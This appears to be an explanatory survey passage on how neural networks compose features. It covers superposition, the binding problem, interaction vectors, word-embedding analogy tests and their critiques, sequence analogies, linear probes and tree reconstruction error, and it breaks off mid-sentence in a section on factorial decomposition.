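# How neural networks combine features: addition, binding and other composition operations

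## Features as directions, and what a sum leaves out

Feature composition is the way a neural network combines its representations of separate properties, such as "red" and "circle", into a representation of something that has several of them. It is a topic in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the internal states of trained networks represent. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have also asked, since at least the early 1960s, how a brain or a network keeps track of which properties belong to which object. The simplest way to combine two representations is to add them, and much current interpretability work assumes that networks do roughly this. But a sum only records which properties are present, not how they are grouped, so a network that has to track who did what to whom must do more than add.

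### Activations as weighted sums

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces one number for each of its units. These numbers are the layer's activations. Together the activations of d units form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space of d dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and its feature vector is the direction in this space that stands for it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the whole state is, to a good approximation, a weighted sum of such vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

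x = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is a vector of length one for feature i, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current input, often 1 for present and 0 for absent. The hypothesis concerns only the step from features to activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input. Whether a representation counts as linear depends on what you take the features to be.

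To read feature i back out, one takes the inner product of x with vᵢ, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

⟨x, vᵢ⟩ = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩, where the sum runs over all the other features j

The last term is interference, the amount that other active features add to the reading. It vanishes if all the feature vectors are at right angles to one another, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d such vectors. It has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, which is enough if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. Suppose five other features are active, each with strength 1, and each overlaps with vᵢ by 0.05. The reading is then off by at most 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 still distinguishes a present feature from an absent one.

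Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn it. They generated inputs with twenty artificial features, each less important to the training objective than the one before, and trained networks to compress them into five dimensions and reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network whose output passed through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, did the same when the features were usually active. As the features became active less often, it kept more than five, at first by placing pairs of features in opposite directions and using the ReLU to filter out small amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

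A network can use one vector to read a feature and a different vector to write it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the probe vector and the representation vector, and note that interference comes only from the overlap between one feature's probe vector and another feature's representation vector. A network can therefore read both "cat" and "happy" without error even if their representation vectors are close together, provided that each feature's probe vector is at right angles to the other's representation vector.

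Most of the evidence on trained networks concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Because the layers add to the stream, a natural first guess is that it holds a weighted sum of feature directions.

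Researchers look for features in a network's activations with two main tools. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a known property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover the property, but the network itself may not use that property. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that learns to reconstruct activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. It finds candidate feature vectors without a predefined list of properties, but its design assumes that the activations are sums.

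The linear representation hypothesis is popular, but how far it holds is still unsettled. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that these papers meant different things by it. The strong version, that all features are directions, has published counterexamples, including language models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers who make such a claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset, and to say whether the claim is about the feature's presence in the activations or the network's use of it. To show why the choice of feature matters, they cite a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear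 probes for black and white stones were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent.

Some of the counterexamples are open to dispute. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports experiments in which compressing ordinary one-dimensional features produced circles of this kind. The paper also describes the sense of linearity that matters most for composition, in which the representation of two features is the sum of their individual representations and scaling a feature scales its vector.

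### Two scenes with one sum

A sum can describe what is present surprisingly well. In an example from *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), the representation of an elephant plus the representation of a pink ball is close to the representation of an image that contains both. But if the vector for a pink ball is just "pink" plus "ball", the same sum would equally represent a pink elephant and a ball of no particular colour.

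Coloured shapes make the point with fewer distractions. Let a network have one vector each for red, blue, circle and square, and let it represent a scene by adding up the vectors for everything in it. Then:

- red circle and blue square: (red + circle) + (blue + square)
- red square and blue circle: (red + square) + (blue + circle)

Addition ignores order and grouping, so the two scenes receive the same vector. Neither a wider layer nor a more complex readout helps, because all later layers receive the same input in both cases. Addition loses relations in the same way. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, a duck perched on a capybara has the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck.

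Binding means recording which features or entities belong together. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described the binding problem for dots on a plane, where one group of units encodes a dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position. This works for a single dot, but with two dots, two units are active in each group, and the activity doesn't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of the problem back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961 and illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear. They use an older name for it, the "superposition catastrophe", where "superposition" means laying the patterns of several objects over one another. This can happen even when there are fewer features than dimensions.

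### Thorpe's four codes

The confusion of the two scenes results from the choice to give colours and shapes separate vectors. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe ordered four ways in which binary units might encode coloured shapes, from "local" to "highly distributed". Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note that shares its title with the 1986 chapter, rearranges them by two separate properties, composition (building an object's code out of parts that recur in other objects) and superposition. It is useful to compare the codes by what a linear readout can select. A linear readout is a later unit that takes a weighted sum of the code and fires when the sum is above some threshold.

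In the local code, each pair of a colour and a shape has its own unit. This code distinguishes the two scenes because "red circle" and "blue square" switch on different units from "red square" and "blue circle". A linear readout can select any set of pairs, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. Olah warns that a linear probe for "red" would succeed on this code by adding up all the units for red things, even though the code has no separate feature for red.

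Thorpe's "semi-local" code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, and represents an object by switching on one of each. This is composition by addition. It needs fewer units than a code with one unit per combination, and a readout that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can easily select everything red or everything square. But that readout cannot select just black circles and white triangles, even with only one object in view. The scores for these two objects add up to the weights for black, circle, white and triangle. The scores for black triangles and white circles have the same total, so the two wanted objects cannot both score above the threshold while the two unwanted ones score below it. The required selection is the exclusive-or pattern with yes and no exchanged. Hinton and colleagues had already described this limitation as another aspect of the binding problem.

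The dense code gives every coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over a handful of units, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. Olah calls this maximal superposition. It needs very few units, but a linear readout can no longer select most colours or shapes, let alone arbitrary sets of pairs. The code also once again represents each pair as a separate item, so a red circle and a red square share no parts.

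The mixed code, which Thorpe called "semi-distributed", keeps separate features for colour and shape and spreads each over several units. Units A and B together might represent green, and units D and E might represent square. Colours share units with other colours, shapes share units with other shapes, and each feature is represented by a direction in activation space instead of a single unit. Interpretability researchers usually mean this arrangement when they speak of superposition in language models.

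Free composition and superposition compete because both use the layer's limited number of patterns. A layer of m binary units has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in every combination, each of the 2ⁿ combinations needs a separate pattern, so n cannot exceed m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the layer can represent up to 2ᵐ features, although retrieving them takes a non-linear step. Twenty units can therefore represent up to 20 features that combine freely, or up to 1,048,576 that never occur together. Sparse features lie between these cases, because only a few are ever active together. Most combinations never occur, which leaves their patterns free for other uses.

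Garg and colleagues have quantified this middle ground. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. If the recovery method may be non-linear, a layer whose width is of the order of k·log(m/k) suffices, a classical result from compressed sensing. If a plain inner product must recover every feature to within an error ε, a width of the order of k²·log m suffices, because the vectors can then be chosen so that no two overlap by more than ε/k, and k active features together disturb any reading by at most ε. They also prove that a much smaller width would not be enough for linear recovery. Increasing the total number of features therefore requires little extra width, while doubling the number that can be active at once roughly quadruples the width that linear reading needs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction in its definitions.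 A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it to a set tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

### The interaction vector

Whether a network composes two features by addition is something one can state exactly. Take two binary features a and b, and let h00 be the representation when neither is present, h10 when only a is, h01 when only b is, and h11 when both are. Then

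h(a,b) = h00 + a·u + b·v + ab·w

where u = h10 − h00 is the separate contribution of a, v = h01 − h00 is that of b, and

w = h11 − h10 − h01 + h00

The interaction vector w is what remains of the combined representation after subtracting the base state and each feature's separate contribution. Composition is additive exactly when w = 0. The four representations are then the corners of a parallelogram, so any three determine the fourth.

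Any four vectors satisfy the formula, so its only empirical content is the size and direction of w. A unit that computes a + b takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four cases, and its component of w is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the unit subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, the values become 0, 0, 0 and 1, and its component of w is 1. One non-linear step can therefore turn an additive representation into one with an interaction, so a measured w applies only to the layer where it was measured. In a trained network, w will hardly ever be exactly zero, so its size relative to u and v matters more in practice, as does whether any later computation depends on it.

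### Pairs within an object and binding between objects

For the coloured shapes, let a = 1 mean red and a = 0 blue, and let b = 1 mean circle and b = 0 square. The red circle is then h11, the blue square h00, the red square h10 and the blue circle h01. If the network represents a scene as the sum of its objects' vectors, the scene with a red circle and a blue square is h11 + h00, and the scene with a red square and a blue circle is h10 + h01. The difference between them is h11 + h00 − h10 − h01, which is the interaction w. The two scenes therefore have different vectors whenever w is non-zero, but the same vector if colour and shape combine additively within each object, because w is then zero.

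A vector for a conjunction serves a different purpose from a solution to the binding problem, though the two are easy to confuse for this reason. As the argument about thresholds showed, a network that must respond to red circles and blue squares, but not to blue circles or red squares, needs an interaction vector even if its inputs never contain more than one object. With only one object, the network doesn't have to track which features belong to which object.

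Conversely, a network can keep objects apart without any vector for a pair of features. Hinton and colleagues proposed using a separate group of units for each role. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, the network puts the pattern for chimpanzees in the "agent" group and the pattern for onions in the "patient" group. A network could likewise store the colour and shape of the left-hand object in one group and those of the right-hand object in another. Colour and shape simply add within each group, so w = 0 there, but a red circle on the left with a blue square on the right still has a different code from a blue circle on the left with a red square on the right.

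Conjunctions can also fail to bind. Suppose a network has a vector for every pairing of colour with shape and every pairing of shape with size, and its input contains two circles, one large and red, the other small and blue. The active pairs are red circle, blue circle, large circle and small circle. A small red circle beside a large blue one activates the same four. Vectors for colour with size would distinguish the two scenes, but the number of units needed rises with each added property. Ten colours and ten shapes need twenty units if each colour and each shape has its own, and a hundred if each pair does. With ten sizes as well, the separate properties need thirty units, the three kinds of pair need three hundred, and the full combinations need a thousand. Hinton and colleagues raised the same problem with conjunctive units for positions on a plane, where precision grows only with the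 square root of the number of units.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The best-known argument that this is a deep limitation comes from philosophy and cognitive science. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought requires representations with a combinatorial structure, made of parts in a definite arrangement as a sentence is. Classical symbolic theories of the mind were committed to such a structure, they argued, but neural network ("connectionist") theories were not. They based their case partly on systematicity, which means that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. *Systematicity redux*, a later article on the dispute, presents the challenge as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a language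 of symbols, they offer no alternative to the symbolic theory.

Many replies followed. The ones that matter for composition construct an operation on vectors that preserves relationships. Wattenberg and Viégas group most of these proposals by whether they bind with matrices, with tensor products (which multiply vectors together instead of adding them) or with references from one token to another. Such a construction answers the charge that networks cannot represent structure, but a sceptic can still raise the other half of the dilemma and say that the network merely implements symbols. That objection matters much more to a theory of the human mind than to interpretability, where finding an implementation of symbolic structure would be welcome.

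## Additive composition and analogy arithmetic

The best-known evidence for additive composition comes from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose closest word vector is "queen". Language models, which compute a new vector for a word in each context, have since replaced these embeddings in most uses. The arithmetic still matters because it directly tests whether an interaction vector is close to zero, and researchers now run versions of it on language models.

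### How the test works

A question in the test reads "a is to a* as b is to what?", for example "man is to woman as king is to what?". To answer it, one

1. subtracts "man" from "woman", which gives the offset of the relation;
2. adds the offset to "king", which gives the point x = woman − man + king;
3. computes the cosine similarity between x and every word vector in the vocabulary (the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles);
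4. strikes "man", "woman" and "king" off the list and answers with the most similar word that remains.

Only the exact expected word counts as correct. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues designed the standard set of 19,544 questions. According to *Rehabilitation of Count-based Models for Word Vector Representations* (2014), 8,869 concern places and family relationships, and 10,675 concern grammar, such as plurals and verb tenses.

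### The parallelogram and the interaction vector

Treat "female" and "royal" as two binary features. Then "man" is h00, "woman" is h10, "king" is h01 and "queen" is h11, and the interaction vector is

w = queen − woman − king + man = queen − x

The term w is the difference between the result of the arithmetic and the vector for "queen". When w = 0, the two are equal and the four word vectors are the corners of a parallelogram.

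A model can pass the test even when w is not zero, because x only has to be closer in direction to "queen" than to any other candidate. How large w can be depends on how far apart the words are, so the score can stay high while w grows if the words also move apart. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of France, Paris, Japan and Tokyo. As the embedding gained dimensions, the computed point moved further from "Tokyo", but the competing words did too, and "Tokyo" remained the nearest.

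As with the coloured shapes, w = 0 also means that a plain sum cannot distinguish a scene with a king and a woman from one with a queen and a man.

### From co-occurrence counts to parallelograms

Nothing in the training of word embeddings refers to analogies. Word2vec, the method that Mikolov and colleagues developed in 2013, learns two vectors for each word, a word vector and a context vector. Training raises the inner product of a word vector with a context vector if the two words occur near each other in text, and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg proved what these inner products become if the vectors can fit the data exactly. In the notation of Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, the result is

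⟨x, c⟩ = PMI(x, c) − log k, with PMI(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ]

Here k is the number of random pairs for each real one. PMI, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Taking the inner product of w with the context vector of any word c, the terms log k and p(c) cancel, which leaves

⟨w, c⟩ = log [ p(c|queen) / p(c|king) ] − log [ p(c|woman) / p(c|man) ]

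So w has no component along c if the two ratios are equal. For example, if "beard" is ten times as likely near "king" as near "queen", it must also be ten times as likely near "man" as near "woman". If the ratios are equal for every context word, and the context vectors span the whole space, w must be zero. The inventors of GloVe, another embedding method, had conjectured such a rule, and Ethayarajh and colleagues proved it for word2vec, assuming an exact fit.

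They also derived a condition on the word pairs themselves. Suppose that every word has the same probability of appearing near itself, and that word vectors and context vectors differ only in scale. The squared length of the offset between words x and y then falls linearly as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) rises. For the four words to form a parallelogram, this quantity has to be the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", and the same for "king" and "man" as for "queen" and "woman". The four points also have to lie in one plane. In measured embeddings, the correlation between this quantity and the length of the offset was moderately strong, at above 0.50.

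This doesn't explain why the ratios should match in real text. To explain it, Arora and colleagues (2016) modelled a text as a random walk of a topic vector over a sphere and assumed that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that measured word2vec vectors generally aren't spread evenly. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) adds that an even spread would give the PMI matrix a set of identical eigenvalues, whereas the eigenvalues measured on Wikipedia cover a broad range. In 2019 Allen and Hospedales derived analogies from paraphrases (roughly, a set of words paraphrases another word if both predict the same contexts) and wrote out the error terms. Ethayarajh and colleagues judge that Allen and Hospedales gave no systematic evidence that the derivation holds in practice.

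Korchinski and colleagues start from the attributes of words. In their model, a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, each written as +1 or −1. Each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently of the others, so that the co-occurrence of words i and j, relative to chance, is a product with one factor for each attribute:

P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = P¹(αᵢ¹, αⱼ¹) × P²(αᵢ², αⱼ²) × … × Pᵈ(αᵢᵈ, αⱼᵈ)

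The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Each term of the sum depends on just two signs a and b, and any symmetric function of two signs has the form δ + η(a + b) + γab. Fixing the context word fixes b, so the term is a constant plus a multiple of a. The entries for word i are therefore a constant plus one contribution from each of its attributes. No term involves two attributes of the same word, so every interaction vector is zero, however strong or weak the attributes are. Factorising the raw ratios instead of their logarithms introduces products of attributes, which are interactions. With raw ratios, analogies are nearly exact only if all the attributes are weak and about equally strong and the embedding has at most d + 1 dimensions.

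On Wikipedia text, too, embeddings built from logarithms solved more analogies than embeddings built from the raw ratios. The model also explains why, surprisingly, analogies between masculine and feminine words survive the deletion of every co-occurrence of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart, such as "king" with "queen", as earlier work had found. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words, and this deletion affects only 256 of the 65,536 entries in its co-occurrence matrix. The other entries, such as those for "king" with "actress", still reflect the difference between masculine and feminine. Korchinski and colleagues made the same kind of deletion in the Wikipedia data and found little loss of accuracy. They call the model a great simplification, since words like "bank" have several senses and some attributes are hierarchical.

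### What training adds

These derivations assume that the embedding has enough dimensions to fit the co-occurrence statistics, but in practice it never does. Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional embeddings for 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec solved 68.0 per cent of the standard analogies. The best 200-dimensional least-squares approximation to the PMI matrix solved only 8.4 per cent, so the fact that word2vec would reproduce this matrix with unlimited dimensions doesn't explain its success. The logarithm in PMI approaches minus infinity for words that hardly ever occur together, and the approximation uses most of its capacity to fit those pairs. Setting negative values to zero raised the score to 50.6 per cent. Korchinski and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a small constant before taking the logarithm.

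Karkada and colleagues replaced the word2vec objective with a polynomial approximation whose training they could solve analytically. The simplified model learns to approximate a matrix with one entry for each pair of words. Each entry is the difference between the pair's observed and chance co-occurrence, divided by the average of the two, so it always lies between −2 and 2. The model solved 65.1 per cent of the analogies, close to word2vec's score.

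In their solution, the model starts from small random vectors and learns the eigenvectors of the matrix one at a time, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. On Wikipedia, the first three corresponded to biography, government and geography. A handful of eigenvectors together carried most of a relation such as the one between "went" and "going", and no single eigenvector represented it. When Karkada and colleagues collected the offsets of about thirty word pairs with the same relation, the offsets looked statistically like one shared vector plus random noise. The shared part grew early in training, and the directions learned later added mainly noise. So w is noise around zero even for a relation that the embedding captures well, and more dimensions can make w larger. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the idea that concepts emerge as principal components of the training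 statistics to models that predict the next token.

Separate yes-or-no attributes should produce parallelograms, but concepts that vary continuously produce other shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry places the months on a closed loop and found the predicted shape in word embeddings and inside large language models.

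Adding offsets can fail when features lie on a circle, because the direction of a step changes around the circle. If a network places the months in order on a circle, with January at 0 degrees and each later month 30 degrees further on, July is at 180 degrees. The analogy "January is to February as July is to what?" is computed by adding the step from January to February to July's position. The result is at about 156 degrees, so the nearest month is June, at 150 degrees, when the correct answer is August, at 210.

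### What the scores measured

The most damaging criticism of the test is that it excludes the input words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test on word2vec embeddings without this exclusion. The nearest word to the computed point was b in 93 per cent of cases and a* in another 5 per cent. For example, when completing "man is to woman as king is to", the method would usually return "king". The offset is often short compared with the distances between words, so adding it to b gives a point that is still close to b.

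Excluding b then makes its nearest neighbour the likely answer. If that neighbour is the expected word, the method succeeds whichever way the offset points. To see how often this happens, Linzen compared the offset method with simpler rules that also exclude the input words. One rule ignores the offset and returns the nearest neighbour of b. It was right 70 per cent of the time for plurals, since "bananas" is already close to "banana". Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the correct plural 45 per cent of the time.

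The offset method beat the simple rules in every category, so the offsets carry some information, though how much depends on the embedding. Linzen trained one embedding on the five words either side of each word, and another on only the two words either side. With five words, the offset method scored 60 per cent overall and the nearest-neighbour rule about 24. With two words, the scores were 53 and about 11. The two-word embedding gives better evidence of consistent offsets, despite its lower score, because the offset method beat the nearest-neighbour rule by about 42 points there, compared with about 36 for the five-word embedding.

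Success also varied widely between relations, from 13 to 90 per cent. The method did well on capitals and comparatives ("bad" to "worse") and poorly on currencies and on turning adjectives into adverbs. An overall percentage hides this variation. It also depends on how many questions each category has, and one category of capitals has 4,524 while the masculine–feminine category has 506.

Reversing the questions is a further check, because if the words form a parallelogram, the offset should work in both directions. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, including falls from 90 to 53 per cent for well-known capitals and from 69 to 17 per cent for American cities and their states. The fall for cities is unsurprising, because a relation that maps many words to one cannot have an exactly constant offset. If the same offset led from every city in Illinois to "Illinois", all those cities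 would have the same vector. This does not explain the fall for capitals, where the relation is one-to-one. Across categories, the change in the offset method's accuracy closely tracked the change in the nearest-neighbour rule's accuracy (a correlation of 0.72), which suggests that much of the drop came from how densely packed the neighbouring words were.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated two properties that the standard analogy score mixes together. The first is that offsets from countries to capitals point in similar directions. This may happen just because countries and capitals form two separate clusters, in which case even mismatched pairs, such as France with London and China with Ottawa, have similar offsets. The second is that correctly matched pairs have more consistent offsets than mismatched ones. Only the second property bears on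 whether the embedding records which capital belongs to which country. They concluded that the standard test is flawed, but that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities.

In *Compositional Approaches for Representing Relations Between Words* (2017), subtracting one word vector from the other captured relations better than the other operations tested. However, *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) describes the offsets within a relation as diverse and notes that the most accurate method at the time did not learn from offsets at all. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), Chen, Peterson and Griffiths compared offsets with people's judgements of how similar two relations are, and found that the parallelogram fits some relations much better than others. Word embeddings are therefore approximately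 additive for some attributes and relations, but fewer than the headline accuracy suggests.

### Analogies between sequences and sentences

Recent work applies the same arithmetic to whole inputs instead of single words. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to copy or reverse sequences of six items. They then tested analogies between the networks' final states. Shortened to three items, an example is

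⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩

where ⟨2 1 7⟩ is the state after the network has read 2, 1, 7. In response to Linzen's criticism they left the input sequences among the candidates. The expected sequence still came first in 99.2 per cent of cases, so nearest neighbours cannot explain the result.

They also ran the test on three current language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and on three embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. For the language models, the sentence vector was the last-layer state at the full stop. Each of the 44,468 analogies changed only the subject or only the object of a sentence such as "the doctor will see the lawyer", and all 29,645 possible sentences were candidate answers. In one of the embedding models, ModernBERT, the offsets of matching sentence pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

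Zhang and McCoy also fitted tensor products to these vectors, which measures additivity more directly. Their fitted model adds one vector each for the subject, verb and object, plus a constant, and has enough dimensions to give each word any vector in each role. On new sentences, it accounted for 90 to 94 per cent of the variance in the embedding models, but only 64 to 74 per cent in the language models. The remaining variance may include interactions between subject, verb and object, or may just reflect an imperfect fit. Either way, a sum over the three slots only roughly describes a language model's state at the full stop, even when all the sentences follow one template.

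### Why any sum over slots closes the parallelogram

Zhang and McCoy show that tensor products predict the sequence analogies. But so does every other code that adds up one vector per slot. Let gᵢ(x) be the vector that a network adds when item x is in position i, and let c be a constant. The state for a three-item sequence is then

h(x₁, x₂, x₃) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₃(x₃)

Now work out ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ one position at a time:

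- first position: g₁(2) − g₁(3) + g₁(3) = g₁(2)
- second position: g₂(1) − g₂(1) + g₂(5) = g₂(5)
- third position: g₃(7) − g₃(0) + g₃(0) = g₃(7)
- constant: c − c + c = c

The total is c + g₁(2) + g₂(5) + g₃(7), which is exactly ⟨2 5 7⟩. The argument requires only that each vector gᵢ(x) dep​end on a single position. If the thirty vectors, one for each of ten digits in each of three positions, were random, the analogy would still hold exactly. With random vectors, "5 in second place" has no more in common with "5 in first place" than with "8 in third place".

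The converse is true as well. Suppose that every analogy of this kind closes exactly. Then ⟨2 5 7⟩ = ⟨2 0 0⟩ − ⟨0 0 0⟩ + ⟨0 5 7⟩, and ⟨0 5 7⟩ = ⟨0 5 0⟩ − ⟨0 0 0⟩ + ⟨0 0 7⟩. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

⟨2 5 7⟩ = ⟨0 0 0⟩ + (⟨2 0 0⟩ − ⟨0 0 0⟩) + (⟨0 5 0⟩ − ⟨0 0 0⟩) + (⟨0 0 7⟩ − ⟨0 0 0⟩)

which is a constant plus one vector for each position. The same steps work for any sequence, so closed analogies and additivity across slots are the same property. They put no further restriction on how the network joins an item to its position, as three very different codes illustrate:

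| Vector for item x in position i | Does the analogy close? | Do ⟨2 5 7⟩ and ⟨7 5 2⟩ differ? | How "5 in first place" relates to "5 in second place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same vector f(x) in every position | yes | no | identical |
| a separate random vector for each item and position | yes | yes | unrelated |
| f(x) multiplied by a matrix for position i | yes | yes, for suitable matrices | a fixed linear map takes one to the other |

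The code that uses f(x) everywhere does no binding, yet it would get a perfect score under Zhang and McCoy's scoring rule, which penalizes the expected answer only when another candidate is strictly more similar. Their networks cannot be using this code, because they reverse sequences without error and so must represent order. Distinguishing the other two codes requires comparing the same change of item in different positions, for example the offset from 1 to 5 in first place with the offset from 1 to 5 in second place. The sequence analogies don't include this comparison, because each has the same change in the same position on both sides.

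## How compositional structure is tested

Analogies between sequences do not show how a network joins an item to its slot or whether it uses the result. Several other tests address these questions. Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "compositional", and *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues, 2024) describes conflicting views even on how to define and evaluate compositional behaviour. Most tests of internal states start from inputs whose structure the researcher already knows, such as the colour and shape of each object.

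Two toy codes make the tests easier to compare. Each uses three units to represent one coloured shape at a time.

| | Additive code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| blue square | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| red square | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| blue circle | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| red circle | (4, 4, 0) | (4, 4, 4) |

In both codes, red separately contributes u = (4, 0, 0) and circle contributes v = (0, 4, 0). In the additive code, w = 0. In the conjunctive code, the third unit is active only for the red circle, so w = (0, 0, 4), which has the same length as u and v.

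### Linear probes and the local code

As Olah warned, a linear probe for "red" succeeds even on the local code, which has one unit for each coloured shape. If the units stand for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, in that order, a red square is (0, 1, 0, 0). A probe with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 1 for both red objects and 0 for both blue ones, although the two red objects share no active unit and w = (1, −1, −1, 1).

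The probe's success shows only that colour is linearly readable. A probe for the exclusive-or of colour and shape gives more evidence about how the two features are combined, because it can succeed only if w is not zero. Neither probe tests whether the network uses the information. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the vector that best predicts a network's behaviour may differ from the vector that best controls it.

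### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned the question of form into a fitting problem. The test needs a set of representations f(x) and, for each input x, a derivation D(x), which is a tree showing how the input is built from primitive parts. For a red circle the derivation is ⟨red, circle⟩. The researcher chooses a distance δ and a composition operation *, and then fits a model f̂ that has one free vector ηᵢ for each primitive dᵢ and builds everything else with the operation:

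f̂(dᵢ) = ηᵢ

f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) * f̂(d′)

The fit chooses the vectors η that bring f̂ as close as possible to f. The tree reconstruction error, or TRE, is the average distance that remains over the n inputs:

TRE = (1/n) Σ δ( f(xᵢ), f̂(D(xᵢ)) )

The fitted vectors need not match any state the network produces. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) uses a stricter variant for phrases in language models. It takes the model's own vectors for the two halves of a phrase and searches a chosen family of functions for the one that best predicts the whole phrase's vector.

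If the operation is addition and δ is squared distance, the additive code has a TRE of 0, with red = (4, 0, 0), circle = (0, 4, 0) and zero vectors for blue and square. For the conjunctive code, the best fit predicts a third coordinate of 3 for the red circle, 1 for the red square and the blue circle, and −1 for the blue square. The true values are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so every prediction is off by 1 and the TRE is 1.

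Changing the composition operation * can reverse the ranking. Suppose that * adds the colour vector x to the shape vector y and also adds x₁y₂/4 to the third coordinate. The same four primitive vectors now rebuild the conjunctive code exactly, but no choice of vectors gives the additive code an error of zero. TRE therefore measures how well one particular operation fits a code.

The operation also must not be too flexible. If every input has a unique derivation, one can define red * circle as whatever vector the network has for a red circle, and do the same for every other pair. This lookup table fits any set of representations with zero error. Andreas concludes that the researcher must choose a restricted family of operations before fitting.

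In one experiment, Andreas trained vectors for words and two-word phrases on 250 million words of news text and measured TRE under addition. The phrases with the lowest errors included "application form" and "polo shirt", and those with the highest included "lip service" and "nest egg". Phrases tended to have lower errors when people rated their meanings as following more closely from their words, but the correlation was modest (−0.34).

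Another experiment used 100 pairs of networks, in which a speaker described two objects to a listener with a string of characters. Each object had two attributes. Plain addition cannot keep two objects apart, so Andreas used the operation Aθ + Bθ′ and fitted the matrices A and B along with the primitive vectors. For a green square and a blue triangle this gives

AA·green + AB·square + BA·blue + BB·triangle

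Exchanging the two shapes now changes the result, even though colour and shape still only add within each object.

Languages with a lower TRE tended to have a smaller gap between familiar and new objects (a correlation of 0.50), but also to earn less reward overall (0.57). Many of them were trivial, since a code that uses the same message for every input is perfectly compositional by this measure even though it communicates nothing. A low TRE was also not necessary for generalising, as two languages with TREs of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same reward on new objects (0.61 and 0.59).

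*Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) controls for representations that are easy to decompose regardless of the labels by dividing the TRE for the real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones. For a constant code, both errors are zero, so the ratio is undefined, which at least makes the problem detectable.

### Factorial decomposition

If the operation is addition, the fit needs only averages. The input is a table with one vector for every combination of feature values. To decompose it, one

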